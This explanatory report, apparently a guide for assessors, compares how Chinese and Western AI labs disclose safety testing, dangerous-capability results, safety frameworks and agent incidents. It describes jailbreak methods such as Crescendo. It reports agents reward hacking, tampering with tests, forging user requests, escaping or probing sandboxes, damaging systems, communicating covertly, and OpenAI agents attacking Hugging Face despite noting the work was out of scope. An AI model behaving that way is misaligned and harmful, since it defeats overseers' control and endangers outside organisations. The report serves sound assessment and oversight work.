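| Tencent | Hunyuan-Large report, November 2024 | None | – |
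| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 launch, April 2025 | No system card | Some scores a month later |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 system card, July 2026 | Harmful requests, honesty, user wellbeing, agent safety, alignment | At launch |

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, MiniMax and Tencent have all released newer models than the ones in their rows, so each "None" applies only to the named document. Tencent's report, from 2024, is the oldest document marked "None". It does not show what the company disclosed for Hy3, released in July 2026, or Hy4 Preview, released that August.

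DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai each published ordinary safety results for one flagship model, then left such results out of the main report on a later one. An assessor therefore can't assume that a lab with a good safety section in one report will include one in the next.

### What the published results contain

Moonshot's K2 report has the most useful safety section of the Chinese launch documents in the table. The company used Promptfoo, an open-source tool that writes attack prompts, and had people review the outcomes. On subjects such as crime, misinformation and privacy, it tried plain requests and four ways of disguising or escalating them.

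K2 handled about 98% of plain harmful requests safely. Its score fell to about 65% under Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and builds to a harmful one over several turns. On crime, it fell from 100% to 56%. The percentages are consistent with roughly a hundred prompts per attack, so differences of five points mean little, but these drops are far too large to be chance.

Moonshot ran the same tests on DeepSeek-V3, R1 and Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model. Qwen3 scored about 86% on harmful requests under Crescendo, well above K2. Alibaba's own Qwen3 report has no equivalent figure, so in the summer of 2025 readers could find one only in Moonshot's paper.

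Z.ai tested GLM-4.5 on SafetyBench, a set of more than 11,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as ethics, illegal activity and mental health. In Z.ai's table, GLM-4.5 scored 89.9%, close to GPT-4.1 at 89.7% and Kimi K2 at 90.5%. Z.ai acknowledged that the model could improve on unfairness and bias. SafetyBench is a weak test of how a model behaves, because a model can pick the safe option from a list and still write a phishing email when someone asks for one. Kimi K2 had the highest of these three scores, but in Moonshot's tests it failed about a third of the harmful requests under Crescendo.

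Alibaba's launch post for Qwen2 reported how often the model gave harmful answers to jailbreak prompts that Alibaba had translated into several languages. The rates were 0% for illegal activity, 2.4% for fraud, 2.5% for privacy violations and 22.9% for pornography. GPT-4's rates were similar, at 0%, 3.4%, 3.4% and 23.6%.

Alibaba's later safety work is easier to miss because it isn't in the reports on its flagship models. In September 2025, the company published a report on Qwen3Guard, a set of models that classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. To show one use for them, it retrained Qwen3-4B, a small model, rewarding safe and helpful answers and penalizing needless refusals. In tests with step-by-step reasoning switched off, the share of safe answers to adversarial prompts rose from 47.5% to 86.5%. Refusals fell from 12.9% to 5.3%, so the model didn't become safer just by refusing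 more.

The first number is more useful to an assessor because it shows that the ordinary Qwen3-4B, which anyone could already download, gave safe answers less than half the time on that test. An assessor who read only the main Qwen3 report would have missed this poor result and written "nothing found" for the model. The result is for the 4-billion-parameter model, and it would be a mistake to apply it to the largest Qwen3, which has more than fifty times as many parameters.

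Moonshot published its cyber figures for K3.1 Pro after SemiAnalysis's cut-off date. They would probably count as a result at launch, because the definition includes dangerous capabilities, but they don't measure how the model handles requests involving self-harm or private data.

### Disclosures that are hard to classify

Some launches come with almost no documentation to check. When V4-Pro-0813 appeared on DeepSeek's API in August 2026, Willison couldn't find an obvious announcement page and linked to another company's listing instead. As far as he could tell, DeepSeek had posted the benchmark scores in a WeChat group, and one person had copied them from there to Reddit and another to the forum Hacker News. An assessor could miss a safety result released this way, so they should record which channels they searched.

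The clearest entry for Concordia's later assessment of that version would be "commissioned by the developer, published by the tester", with the date. DeepSeek deserves some credit for it, but less than if the results had come out with the model.

Tests that a developer had no part in should be counted separately. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1-Flash-1017 without funding, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. These evaluations are useful evidence about the model, but they don't make DeepSeek any more transparent.

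Safety work without a published test result is another difficult case. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) describes Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 and its billion-dollar investment in interpretability, research into what happens inside a model. Either could reduce risk more than another benchmark table would, but under SemiAnalysis's definition, neither would count unless Z.ai also published a finding about the model.

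### The missing American count

SemiAnalysis did not produce comparable figures for American developers. Reuters notes only that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or cards for some major launches. The 3.6% figure for China therefore cannot be compared with an American percentage, and comparing it with an assumed 100% would be unfair.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 through its API in April 2025, in three sizes and without a system card, explaining that it wasn't a frontier model. The next month, OpenAI published safety scores for it on a web page that covers many models. Under SemiAnalysis's rules, GPT-4.1 would at best count as having a result after launch, and only if the researchers looked beyond the usual release documents. A full American count would include many such releases, along with small open models, dated snapshots and research projects.

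For flagships, however, the difference is large and doesn't depend on the unit of counting. Anthropic published the Opus 5 card with the model, and its cards regularly include the kind of ordinary safety results that the V4 and Qwen3 reports lack. In the Claude Opus 4 card, for instance, Anthropic reported that the model responded harmlessly to 98.4% of requests that broke its rules and refused 0.07% of harmless ones. Moonshot's K2 tests don't include a comparable refusal rate for harmless requests.

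Anthropic and Moonshot each chose their own tests, so K2's 98% and Opus 4's 98.4% are not comparable. Outside testing partly makes up for this. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the reviewers credited OpenAI with strong external testing and a comparatively broad assessment of risks.

A fair comparison of the two countries would be based on each company's most capable model at the end of every quarter, and on whether a safety-test result for that specific model was public on the day it launched. It would cover a few dozen models instead of 857, and companies couldn't change the outcome by releasing a model in more sizes.

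## Looking for dangerous-capability tests and safety frameworks

In its 3.6% figure, SemiAnalysis counts a test for offensive language the same as a test for help with biological weapons. According to The Indian Express, the firm also made a narrower claim, that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyber attack, biology and loss of control. Checking that claim takes more than a search for scores, because a score alone doesn't show whether a model is too dangerous to release.

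### What a complete disclosure contains

A complete disclosure has six parts:

1. Threat model. Who might use the model to cause what harm, and what stops them now? In biology, it might be a science graduate who can find a pathogen's genetic sequence but can't get the laboratory work to succeed.
2. Test. The tasks should measure the step that stops such a person. Troubleshooting a failed experiment is a better test of that than a virology quiz.
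3. Elicitation, which is the effort to draw out the model's full ability. Testers should switch off refusals, supply good tools and allow repeated attempts.
4. Threshold. Before testing, the developer should state what result would change its plans.
5. Result, with the model version and the number of attempts.
6. Decision. What did the developer do about the result, and who had the authority to stop the release?

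Testers can easily put too little effort into elicitation, and this can greatly change a result. If a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt, a test with one attempt gives a 5% success rate, but an attacker who can try 30 times has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers of open-weight models should also measure what a well-resourced attacker could get out of a model by fine-tuning it. They want lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones, since the developer can't monitor users or withdraw the weights.

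A safety framework sets the threat models, thresholds and decision rules in advance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) divides the work into identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote an example framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU's code of practice. An assessor can compare a lab's framework with this example to see which sections are missing.

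### A Western card and its gaps

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers biology much more completely than cyberattacks. Anthropic has since released newer models and rewritten its policy, so the thresholds below are the ones it used for that card.

Anthropic used two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such a weapon, and the higher one if it could substantially strengthen a state programme with moderate resources. Anthropic tested versions of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals, judged that the model had not reached the higher threshold, and released it with the safeguards designed for the lower one.

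The word "substantially" is the weak point because it isn't quantified. Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out the higher threshold with confidence. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyberattack capabilities, so no score could trigger a decision under it. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, with 30 attempts at each. It also solved 66% of CyberGym, in which a model must reproduce known software flaws. Anthropic acknowledges in the model's card that its benchmarks could no longer track the model's progress, which leaves readers without a measured upper limit on what the model can do.

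### Partial disclosures by Chinese developers

Z.ai came closest to a full cyber disclosure in August 2026, with its model card for *GLM-5.3*. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so on that test alone the three would look equally dangerous. GLM-5.3 did less well on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks. It completed 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, compared with 39 for its predecessor and 293 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

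Z.ai explains its test settings well. It ran the model at maximum reasoning effort and restricted its internet access to prevent cheating. The notes also show that ExploitGym's six-hour time limit favours fast models. Z.ai assumed speeds of 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, so GLM-5.3 could write almost three times as much in that time. This may explain part of GLM-5.3's lead over K3, which completed 70 tasks.

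Other parts of the elicitation are weaker. The CyberGym and ExploitGym scores come from single runs, and the notes don't mention a version with refusals switched off. If GLM-5.3 declined some tasks, its scores understate what it can do. Anyone can edit the weights to remove refusals, and *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic weakened refusals this way in its own tests.

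The card describes the cyber ability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than Z.ai expected. But according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks. Both can be true if the training worked better than Z.ai had planned, but "emergent" on its own would wrongly suggest to readers that the ability arose without targeted training.

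Z.ai also announced a two-week delay in releasing the weights while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and it gave selected security partners access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying a delay on safety grounds, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

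The card doesn't report what the two weeks of testing found, or what results would have led the lab to keep the weights private. It also reports no biology or loss-of-control tests. On the six-part list, GLM-5.3 therefore has a test, a result, a decision and some elicitation for cyber attack, but no threshold.

Z.ai can also remove its disclosures. It launched a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects alongside the model. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that Z.ai later took the ledger off its website and now says it will publish findings through state vulnerability databases. Assessors should save a dated copy of any page they rely on.

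Moonshot compares Kimi K3.1 Pro's cyber result with that of a version trained without risk-reduction measures, which scored 9.5 points higher. The GLM-5.3 card has no such comparison. For an open-weight model, the next question is how much fine-tuning it would take to recover those 9.5 points. If a few hours were enough, the higher score would be the better guide to what an attacker could do.

Alibaba has disclosed some information related to loss of control, and the Future of Life Institute credited it with being more transparent than its peers about its models' propensity for misalignment. The closest comparable result for DeepSeek is the shutdown test in Concordia's assessment of V4-Pro-0813, but that assessment came out too late to count as a disclosure at launch.

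*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions an anonymous source who claims that DeepSeek runs dangerous-capability tests before releases without publishing them. Nobody has verified this, so it doesn't change DeepSeek's entry.

These cases don't contradict SemiAnalysis's claim, because none is a developer's own release document covering all three areas. But the standard is demanding enough that a Chinese lab with an excellent cyber report and nothing on biology would fail it, as would some Western developers. The FLI reviewers found "gaping holes" in the tests of Elon Musk's company xAI, including a lack of data on automated AI research.

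### Promises to publish

Since 2024, three documents have set expectations for Chinese developers. Governments and companies agreed on the first at a summit in Seoul, and China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance organised the second. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote the third with Concordia AI.

| Document | Who it covers | What it asks them to publish | What has appeared |
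|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Zhipu (Z.ai) and 15 other original signatories | A safety framework for severe risks, by February 2025 | No framework from Z.ai by June 2026 |
| Chinese industry safety commitments, December 2024 | 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu | Safety practices, and models' abilities and limits | General statements, and safety results for some models |
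| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, July 2025 | Any developer that chooses to adopt it | Nothing binding | Shanghai AI Laboratory's own test reports, in 2025 and 2026 |

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, made the most specific promise when it signed the Seoul commitments. Signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below them. They could withhold commercially sensitive details, but not the whole framework. Z.ai missed the deadline for publishing its framework by well over a year. MiniMax joined the commitments later, so an assessor should look for its framework too.

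The Chinese industry commitments are harder to break because they require less. Companies promised to test their models, including with simulated attacks, and to be more transparent, but they didn't promise to adopt a safety framework, set thresholds or publish a result for each model. A company could arguably keep the transparency promise by publishing a few paragraphs on its website.

A related scheme could produce more specific evidence. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) says that CAICT, a state-linked research academy, invited companies to register their models for assessment in June and July. CAICT planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. Participation is voluntary, so a company with a poor model can stay out. A certificate is useful to an assessor only if it comes with the model version, the tests and the scores.

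China has no public body that clearly fills this gap. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes mainly represented the country abroad and did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself.

### The Shanghai framework and its test reports

The Shanghai framework defines a yellow line as an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, and a red line as an unacceptable outcome. Models below the yellow line are in the green zone.

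Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied this scheme to models from several Chinese and Western developers. It covered seven areas, including cyber attack, biological and chemical risks, strategic deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line in any area, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber attack. Some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for deception or self-replication.

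Published tests of Chinese models in all three of SemiAnalysis's areas existed in 2025, but they came from another institution, so they count as outside tests.

The update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added 17 difficult scenarios to its cyber benchmark and tested a method for repairing flaws automatically. But it covered only five areas: cyber attack, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. Its most recent biology results are therefore in the 2025 report, which tested older models. The 2025 finding that no model crossed the yellow line for cyber attack is also out of date for models as capable as GLM-5.3. In August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that multiple models had crossed a key threshold on Concordia's own risk monitor. Concordia had launched a new version of the monitor in July.

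### The framework Z.ai helped to write

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published the open-weight framework by Tse and colleagues as a companion to version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework. Three of its eight contributors work at Z.ai. It makes recommendations to developers in general, so it isn't the document Zhipu promised in Seoul. Z.ai doesn't commit to following the recommendations or name anyone at the company who could stop a release.

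Its advice is quite demanding. It recommends releasing the weights in full only for models in the green zone, where the risk stays acceptable even after someone removes the safeguards. Developers should restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models and suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line. Tse and colleagues warn that most post-training safeguards are fragile. They cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. They consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data one of the most durable defences, though a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

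The method for setting thresholds is less precise. A model crosses the threshold when the places where people use it, the people who might misuse it and the abilities they could extract together exceed society's capacity to absorb harm. None of these four factors has a unit of measurement, so two careful assessors could disagree about the same model and neither could show that the other was wrong. Anthropic's use of "substantially" creates much the same problem.

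GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release, but Tse and colleagues don't say which zone it belonged to. They also call worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release", but Z.ai's card for GLM-5.3 reports no such test. Z.ai may have run one during the two-week delay. If it did, publishing the results would show that it follows its own advice.

The framework omits loss of control from its list of risks because, its contributors argue, there is no substantial evidence that open weights make that risk worse than closed ones do. That is debatable, since the same document notes that developers can't recall open weights and that fixes reach only the people who choose to install them. Both would matter if a model resisted its operators. The omission doesn't excuse developers from testing for loss of control, because the companion document still includes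 red lines for it.

### What the companies told FLI

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for its summer index until 3 June 2026, before GLM-5.3 and the open-weight framework came out. It found no published safety framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and advised all three to publish one along with their governance structure. Reviewers also objected to leaving extreme risks entirely to government guidance, which they called "complete passivity". The advice is worded identically for each company, so any differences between them have to be found in other parts of the index.

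Z.ai answered FLI's 35-question survey, but Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not. xAI and the French developer Mistral also submitted no answers, so the failure to reply was not limited to Chinese companies. The reviewers described Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers, with some arrangements for responding to incidents and for limiting threats from models it uses internally. At Alibaba, they noted a two-layer approach involving the Qwen team and the company's security team. These are signs of safety work, but an outsider cannot learn from them what test result would make either company hold back a model.

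### Published frameworks and restraint

Western developers have published much more, but their frameworks have not held them to their strongest promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they came close to their red lines. Some, including Anthropic in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026), made a pause depend on what competitors do. The reviewers asked Anthropic to reverse the change.

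The frameworks also leave open who decides whether to release a model. OpenAI's leadership can override its internal safety advisory group, and FLI found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. An assessor who gives credit for a framework should therefore check whether it names a decision-maker and whether the company has changed the framework's terms since the last model.

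Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks although it had no safety framework of its own, so a lab can show some restraint without written rules. But published rules make it easier to see when a lab weakens its commitments. Critics could compare Anthropic's old pause pledge with its new one because both were public. If Z.ai releases its next hacking-capable model without a delay, critics will have no published commitment to compare that decision with.

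## Finding reports of agent misbehaviour and security incidents

Chinese labs publish facts about agents that misbehave, but mostly in passages on training infrastructure, where a reader looking for a safety section would miss them. Most of these passages are about reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing it as intended. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, recalls an example from 2016, when OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game and used the game's points as the reward. Instead of finishing the race, the agent learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same three targets repeatedly, which could earn more points than human players got.

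Coding agents have more ways to get a reward without doing the work. Suppose an agent must fix a bug, and the reward is 1 if the software passes its tests. The agent could fix the bug, copy a finished fix from somewhere on the machine or online, or tamper with the tests. All three earn the same reward, so training reinforces whichever method the agent used. DeepSeek used rules and software tests for R1 because models learn to fool neural graders, but an agent with access to a computer can also pass tests without fixing the bug itself.

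This is a quality problem for the engineers, because false rewards spoil training runs and inflate benchmark scores, and crashes waste computing time. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes an experiment suggesting that it is also a safety problem. Researchers trained a model of the same class as Anthropic's Opus on many tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulated cyber tests, the model then broke out of its sandbox (the isolated environment in which an agent runs), stole credentials and attacked third parties' systems to get an answer key. The researchers had left out the precautions they normally take, so the result is evidence that reward hacking can lead to such behaviour, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

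*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, cites a finding that in 72% of reward-hacking episodes the model gave explicit reasons for the hack in its written reasoning. A lab that keeps its training logs could therefore count many of these episodes.

### DeepSeek's account

DeepSeek has disclosed the most. Its September 2026 report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, covers the subject in one paragraph of a section about running agents on a massive scale. DeepSeek writes that during training it "frequently" saw agents attempt reward hacking or crash their environment by accident. Some exploited recently disclosed software vulnerabilities. Others got answers from package mirrors, which are local copies of public software libraries, or deleted system files. If an agent crashes its environment, DeepSeek counts the attempt as a failure and sends the training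 software a "repercussion" signal.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from that month, has much more. It describes the platform that ran the agents for DeepSeek's models from V3.2 to V4.1. One unit of the platform runs about three million sandboxes a day.

Some agents searched the platform's logs for leftover answers or tried to forge user requests. After DeepSeek restricted access to files, one agent tried to get around the restriction and damaged the filesystem so badly that it shut down. Agents also scanned for reachable services outside their sandboxes and downloaded existing versions of the code they were supposed to write.

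Other failures were accidents. One agent crashed the core of the operating system with an overly broad file search. During a hacking exercise, another attacked its own container instead of the target machine. A third started a command that prints endlessly, and the platform stored tens of gigabytes of the output.

DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash report lists a filesystem flaw among the vulnerabilities that agents "exploited". In the other DeepSeek document, Huang and colleagues describe what seems to be the same episode as an attempt, and don't say that the agent ever read the protected files. Colville's summary says that DeepSeek's model tried to forge official system instructions, but the paper says it tried to forge user requests. An assessor should quote the original paper and keep attempts separate from successes.

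DeepSeek doesn't give counts or dates for these episodes or say which model was involved in each. It responded by tightening controls on files and network access, but the paper's experiments measure speed and memory use, not whether the controls work. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the controls address only part of the problem.

*K2-Horizon* gives a specific rate, while DeepSeek says only "frequently", which could mean 1% or 30%. Its developers had a judge review the full record of 500 attempts that had passed a test of agent skills. The judge flagged 24 of them (4.8%) as reward hacking, and all 24 came from 10 of the 89 tasks. Another lab could compare its own rate with this one.

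### The other Chinese labs

Moonshot describes problems with Kimi K3 in two documents. Its launch post, *Kimi K3*, lists "excessive proactiveness" as a limitation. When K3 runs into a minor problem or an unclear request, it may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf, so Moonshot advises developers to write explicit limits into the model's instructions. According to Colville, Moonshot also disclosed that K3 sometimes crashed its training systems in early tests, because more capable agents "explore more aggressively". Colville found nothing from Moonshot about K3 leaving its sandbox to look for answers.

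Frontier Security, an American company, tested K3 in a sandbox from the British government's AI Security Institute. The Star's *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* (2026) reported that the model "broke out" but did not try to breach other companies' websites. Colville says the sandbox was misconfigured, because it let the model reach a list of selected sites, and that K3 went straight to one of them, the code-sharing site GitHub. If so, "broke out" is too strong, but the test is still evidence that K3 will use whatever access it has.

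Colville's survey of 2026 papers is also the source for the remaining labs, so these entries need checking against the labs' own documents:

- Z.ai and Xiaomi both reported agents that used the network access their sandboxes allowed to look for answers elsewhere, including on GitHub.
- Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper in June on rewarding coding agents. It concluded that reward hacking is not a bug that developers can patch, but an "inevitable consequence" of prolonged training towards an imperfect goal.
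- In late September, Alibaba compared its Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave the sandbox for answers, and Qwen3.8 tried too. Alibaba didn't measure whether the attempts succeeded.
- MiniMax wrote candidly in blog posts about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and in training realistic chatbots. It didn't say whether its agents had tried to leave their sandboxes.

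Alibaba competes with Z.ai, so its ranking needs confirmation from someone else. Its admission about Qwen3.8 is easier to believe.

American companies also put such admissions in engineering papers. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's sandbox service and mentions, in a passage on grading, that an earlier agent had bypassed its tests. It also reports that in one check, all six sandboxes labelled as cut off from the internet could reach it, because the software that applied the label had not installed the block. A lab's statement that its agents had no internet access may therefore be mistaken even if it is sincere.

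### No reported harm to outsiders

Colville found no Chinese paper that disclosed a cybersecurity incident in another organisation's systems, and no outside evaluator with evidence of one. His claim that no lab disclosed an agent breaking through a properly secured sandbox is less certain. DeepSeek says its agents exploited known flaws, including one in the software it uses to restrict them, but doesn't say whether any agent got out. People could also disagree about whether a sandbox with a known flaw was properly secured.

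OpenAI's agents did harm an outside company, in July 2026. During internal cyber tests, they got onto the internet and attacked the live systems of Hugging Face. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reconstructs the events:

- 12 May: an agent in training left a note for other agents, asking for a missing file. Agents later used an internal software repository to communicate.
- 26 May: agents began to reach the internet through a flaw in that repository. An internal team noticed problems in late May, but nobody responded adequately to its warning.
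- 4 July: the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the service and erased their message board in the process.
- 8 July: agents working on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark that Z.ai also used, set the board up again.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it.
- 20 July: OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. It disclosed this the next day.

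Outside investigators published their findings later. They counted about 1,200 agents on the board between 8 and 13 July, about 700 of which took part in the attack (*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, 2026). METR found that agents joined in even after writing in their reasoning that the activity was out of scope.

Until early July, OpenAI's records would have looked much like the episodes in DeepSeek's paper. Agents looking for answers misused a service that supplied software packages, and something crashed. An engineer describing OpenAI's infrastructure just after the 4 July outage might have covered all this in one paragraph. Passages like DeepSeek's are therefore worth treating as possible near misses, although nothing in them shows that DeepSeek's agents came close to attacking anyone.

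The victim, the developer and the investigators each informed the public about the OpenAI case. Colville argues that victims and developers are less reliable sources in China, where companies must report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. US federal law doesn't guarantee public disclosure either, so OpenAI's account was largely voluntary.

His argument is strongest when the victim is also Chinese. A foreign victim could still go public, as Hugging Face did, but it might not be able to tell whose agents had attacked it. The developer may not know either. OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own agents until a week after the last activity the investigators counted, so a lab may say nothing because it hasn't noticed.

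### Z.ai's list of vulnerabilities

Z.ai launched a ledger of vulnerabilities with GLM-5.3 and later took it down. The ledger covered flaws in other people's software rather than incidents at Z.ai, but it gave outsiders some idea of what the model could find and what was happening to the findings.

According to *GLM-5.3*, an outside article on the model, the ledger held 2,436 findings on 18 August, of which only 53 were disclosed. The other 2,383 were under embargo, which normally gives a program's maintainers time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. Of all the findings, 1,097 were rated critical or high. Several organisations submitted findings, including Clouditera Security with 1,364 (56%) and a laboratory at Tsinghua University with 325, so the total is a poor measure of what Z.ai itself found with the model.

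Colville reports that Z.ai had claimed to list only vulnerabilities that were already public. That claim is hard to reconcile with 2,383 embargoed findings, unless the ledger counted them without describing them.

Chinese rules govern how companies disclose such flaws, and Colville sees Z.ai's switch to state vulnerability databases as a sign that labs can run their own disclosure channels only while the government allows it. He may well be right, but he cites no order to Z.ai and no explanation from the company. Removing the ledger also made follow-up harder, because outsiders could have used it to see how many of the embargoed flaws the maintainers eventually fixed. The ledger is best listed as "published, later withdrawn", with the dates.

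### How to search a report

The contents page is a poor guide to where a report discusses agent misbehaviour or security incidents. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash report has a paragraph headed "Mitigation of Misbehaving Agents", but its contents page lists only the section that contains it, "Running Agents at Massive Scale: DSec". In *DeepSeek-V4*, the place to start is a section on sandbox infrastructure, under post-training.

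A full-text search is a better way to find these reports, using the terms "reward hacking", "misbehav", "sandbox", "unintended", "leak", "crash", "shortcut" and "proactive". In Chinese documents, 奖励黑客 and 奖励作弊 both mean reward hacking, and 沙箱 and 沙盒 both mean sandbox. Searching separately for the names of internal systems also helps. For example, searching for "DSec" leads from one paragraph in the model's report to the full paper, whose title doesn't include a model's name.

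Appendices and notes on benchmarks can also contain reports of misbehaviour. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents, has an appendix on reward hacking and "environment integrity". It reports that models copied existing solutions during training and during evaluation on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The researchers removed the leaked solutions. If another lab doesn't mention such a check, its agents may have gained part of their score the same way.

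For each passage, an assessor should note the model version, whether the behaviour happened in training, testing or a public product, and whether the agent succeeded. The assessor should also note whether the behaviour affected anything outside the company and whether the lab says how many times it happened. Most of the Chinese disclosures above omit several of these details.

Even a complete set of such notes would not amount to incident reporting. Labs publish papers when they have a model or system to present, and they choose which failures to include. The papers also cover only what happens on the lab's own computers, not what an open-weight model does after someone else downloads it. They also come too late to help a victim. Hugging Face needed to know within days whose agents had been in its systems, but DeepSeek's fullest account covers every model from V3.2 to V4.1 and doesn't date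 any of the episodes.

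## What the law requires labs to report, in China and abroad

Labs choose which misbehaving agents to mention in their papers, but have less choice about what they tell regulators. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a Chinese company must give regulators its test questions, its list of blocked words and an account of its training data, but very little of this information reaches anyone else.

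### From security assessment to filing number

The main rule for launching a chatbot in China is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes ordinary public chatbots. Article 2 exempts companies that develop a model without offering a service to the public in China, so a company that only posted weights for download could argue that it did not have to file anything.

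| Step | Rule | Who receives the information | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security assessment | Interim Measures, Article 17 | Provincial and national CAC | Nothing |
| Generative AI filing | Interim Measures, Article 17 | Provincial and national CAC | Product, company, province, filing number, date |
| Algorithm filing | Algorithm recommendation provisions (2022), Article 24 | CAC | The algorithm's name, type and purpose, with a short description |
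| Labelling | Labelling measures and standard GB 45438-2025 | Users and online platforms | A visible label, plus hidden data in files |
| Serious incident | Cybersecurity incident reporting measures (2025) | Usually the provincial CAC, within four hours | Nothing, unless someone chooses to publish |
| Software flaw | Vulnerability provisions (2021) | The software's maker, which has two days to tell the industry ministry | Usually nothing until a fix exists |

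The company sends its assessment report to the provincial CAC office, along with its blocked words, test questions, user agreement and rules for labelling training data. Officials there can test the model before they pass the file to Beijing. If the filing succeeds, the CAC adds the chatbot to a public list, and the app must display the model's name and filing number. A company that builds an app on another company's filed model goes through a shorter registration.

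An outsider can therefore confirm when a product received its filing number. The list has no test scores, and it usually gives a product name instead of a model version, so readers can't tell from it whether the filing covered the version they are using.

### What the tests measure

The assessment follows a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect that November. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as recommended, not mandatory. But its introduction says that it supports filing, so a company that ignores it risks problems with its filing. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax helped to draft it.

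For the Hangzhou company, the main steps are these:

1. Check the training data. The company samples each source before and after collection, and drops any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". Reviewers then read at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean.
2. Test the answers. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. People judge the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them, and software judges at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
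3. Test the refusals. The company writes 500 or more questions that the model should refuse and another 500 or more that it should answer. On samples of at least 300 from each set, it must refuse at least 95% of the first and no more than 5% of the second.
4. Keep the tests current. The company updates the questions monthly and its list of at least 10,000 keywords weekly, and it repeats the assessment after any important change to the model.

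The second set of refusal questions has to include some on China's political system, history and heroes. To pass, a model has to give acceptable answers to these questions rather than refuse whenever a subject is sensitive.

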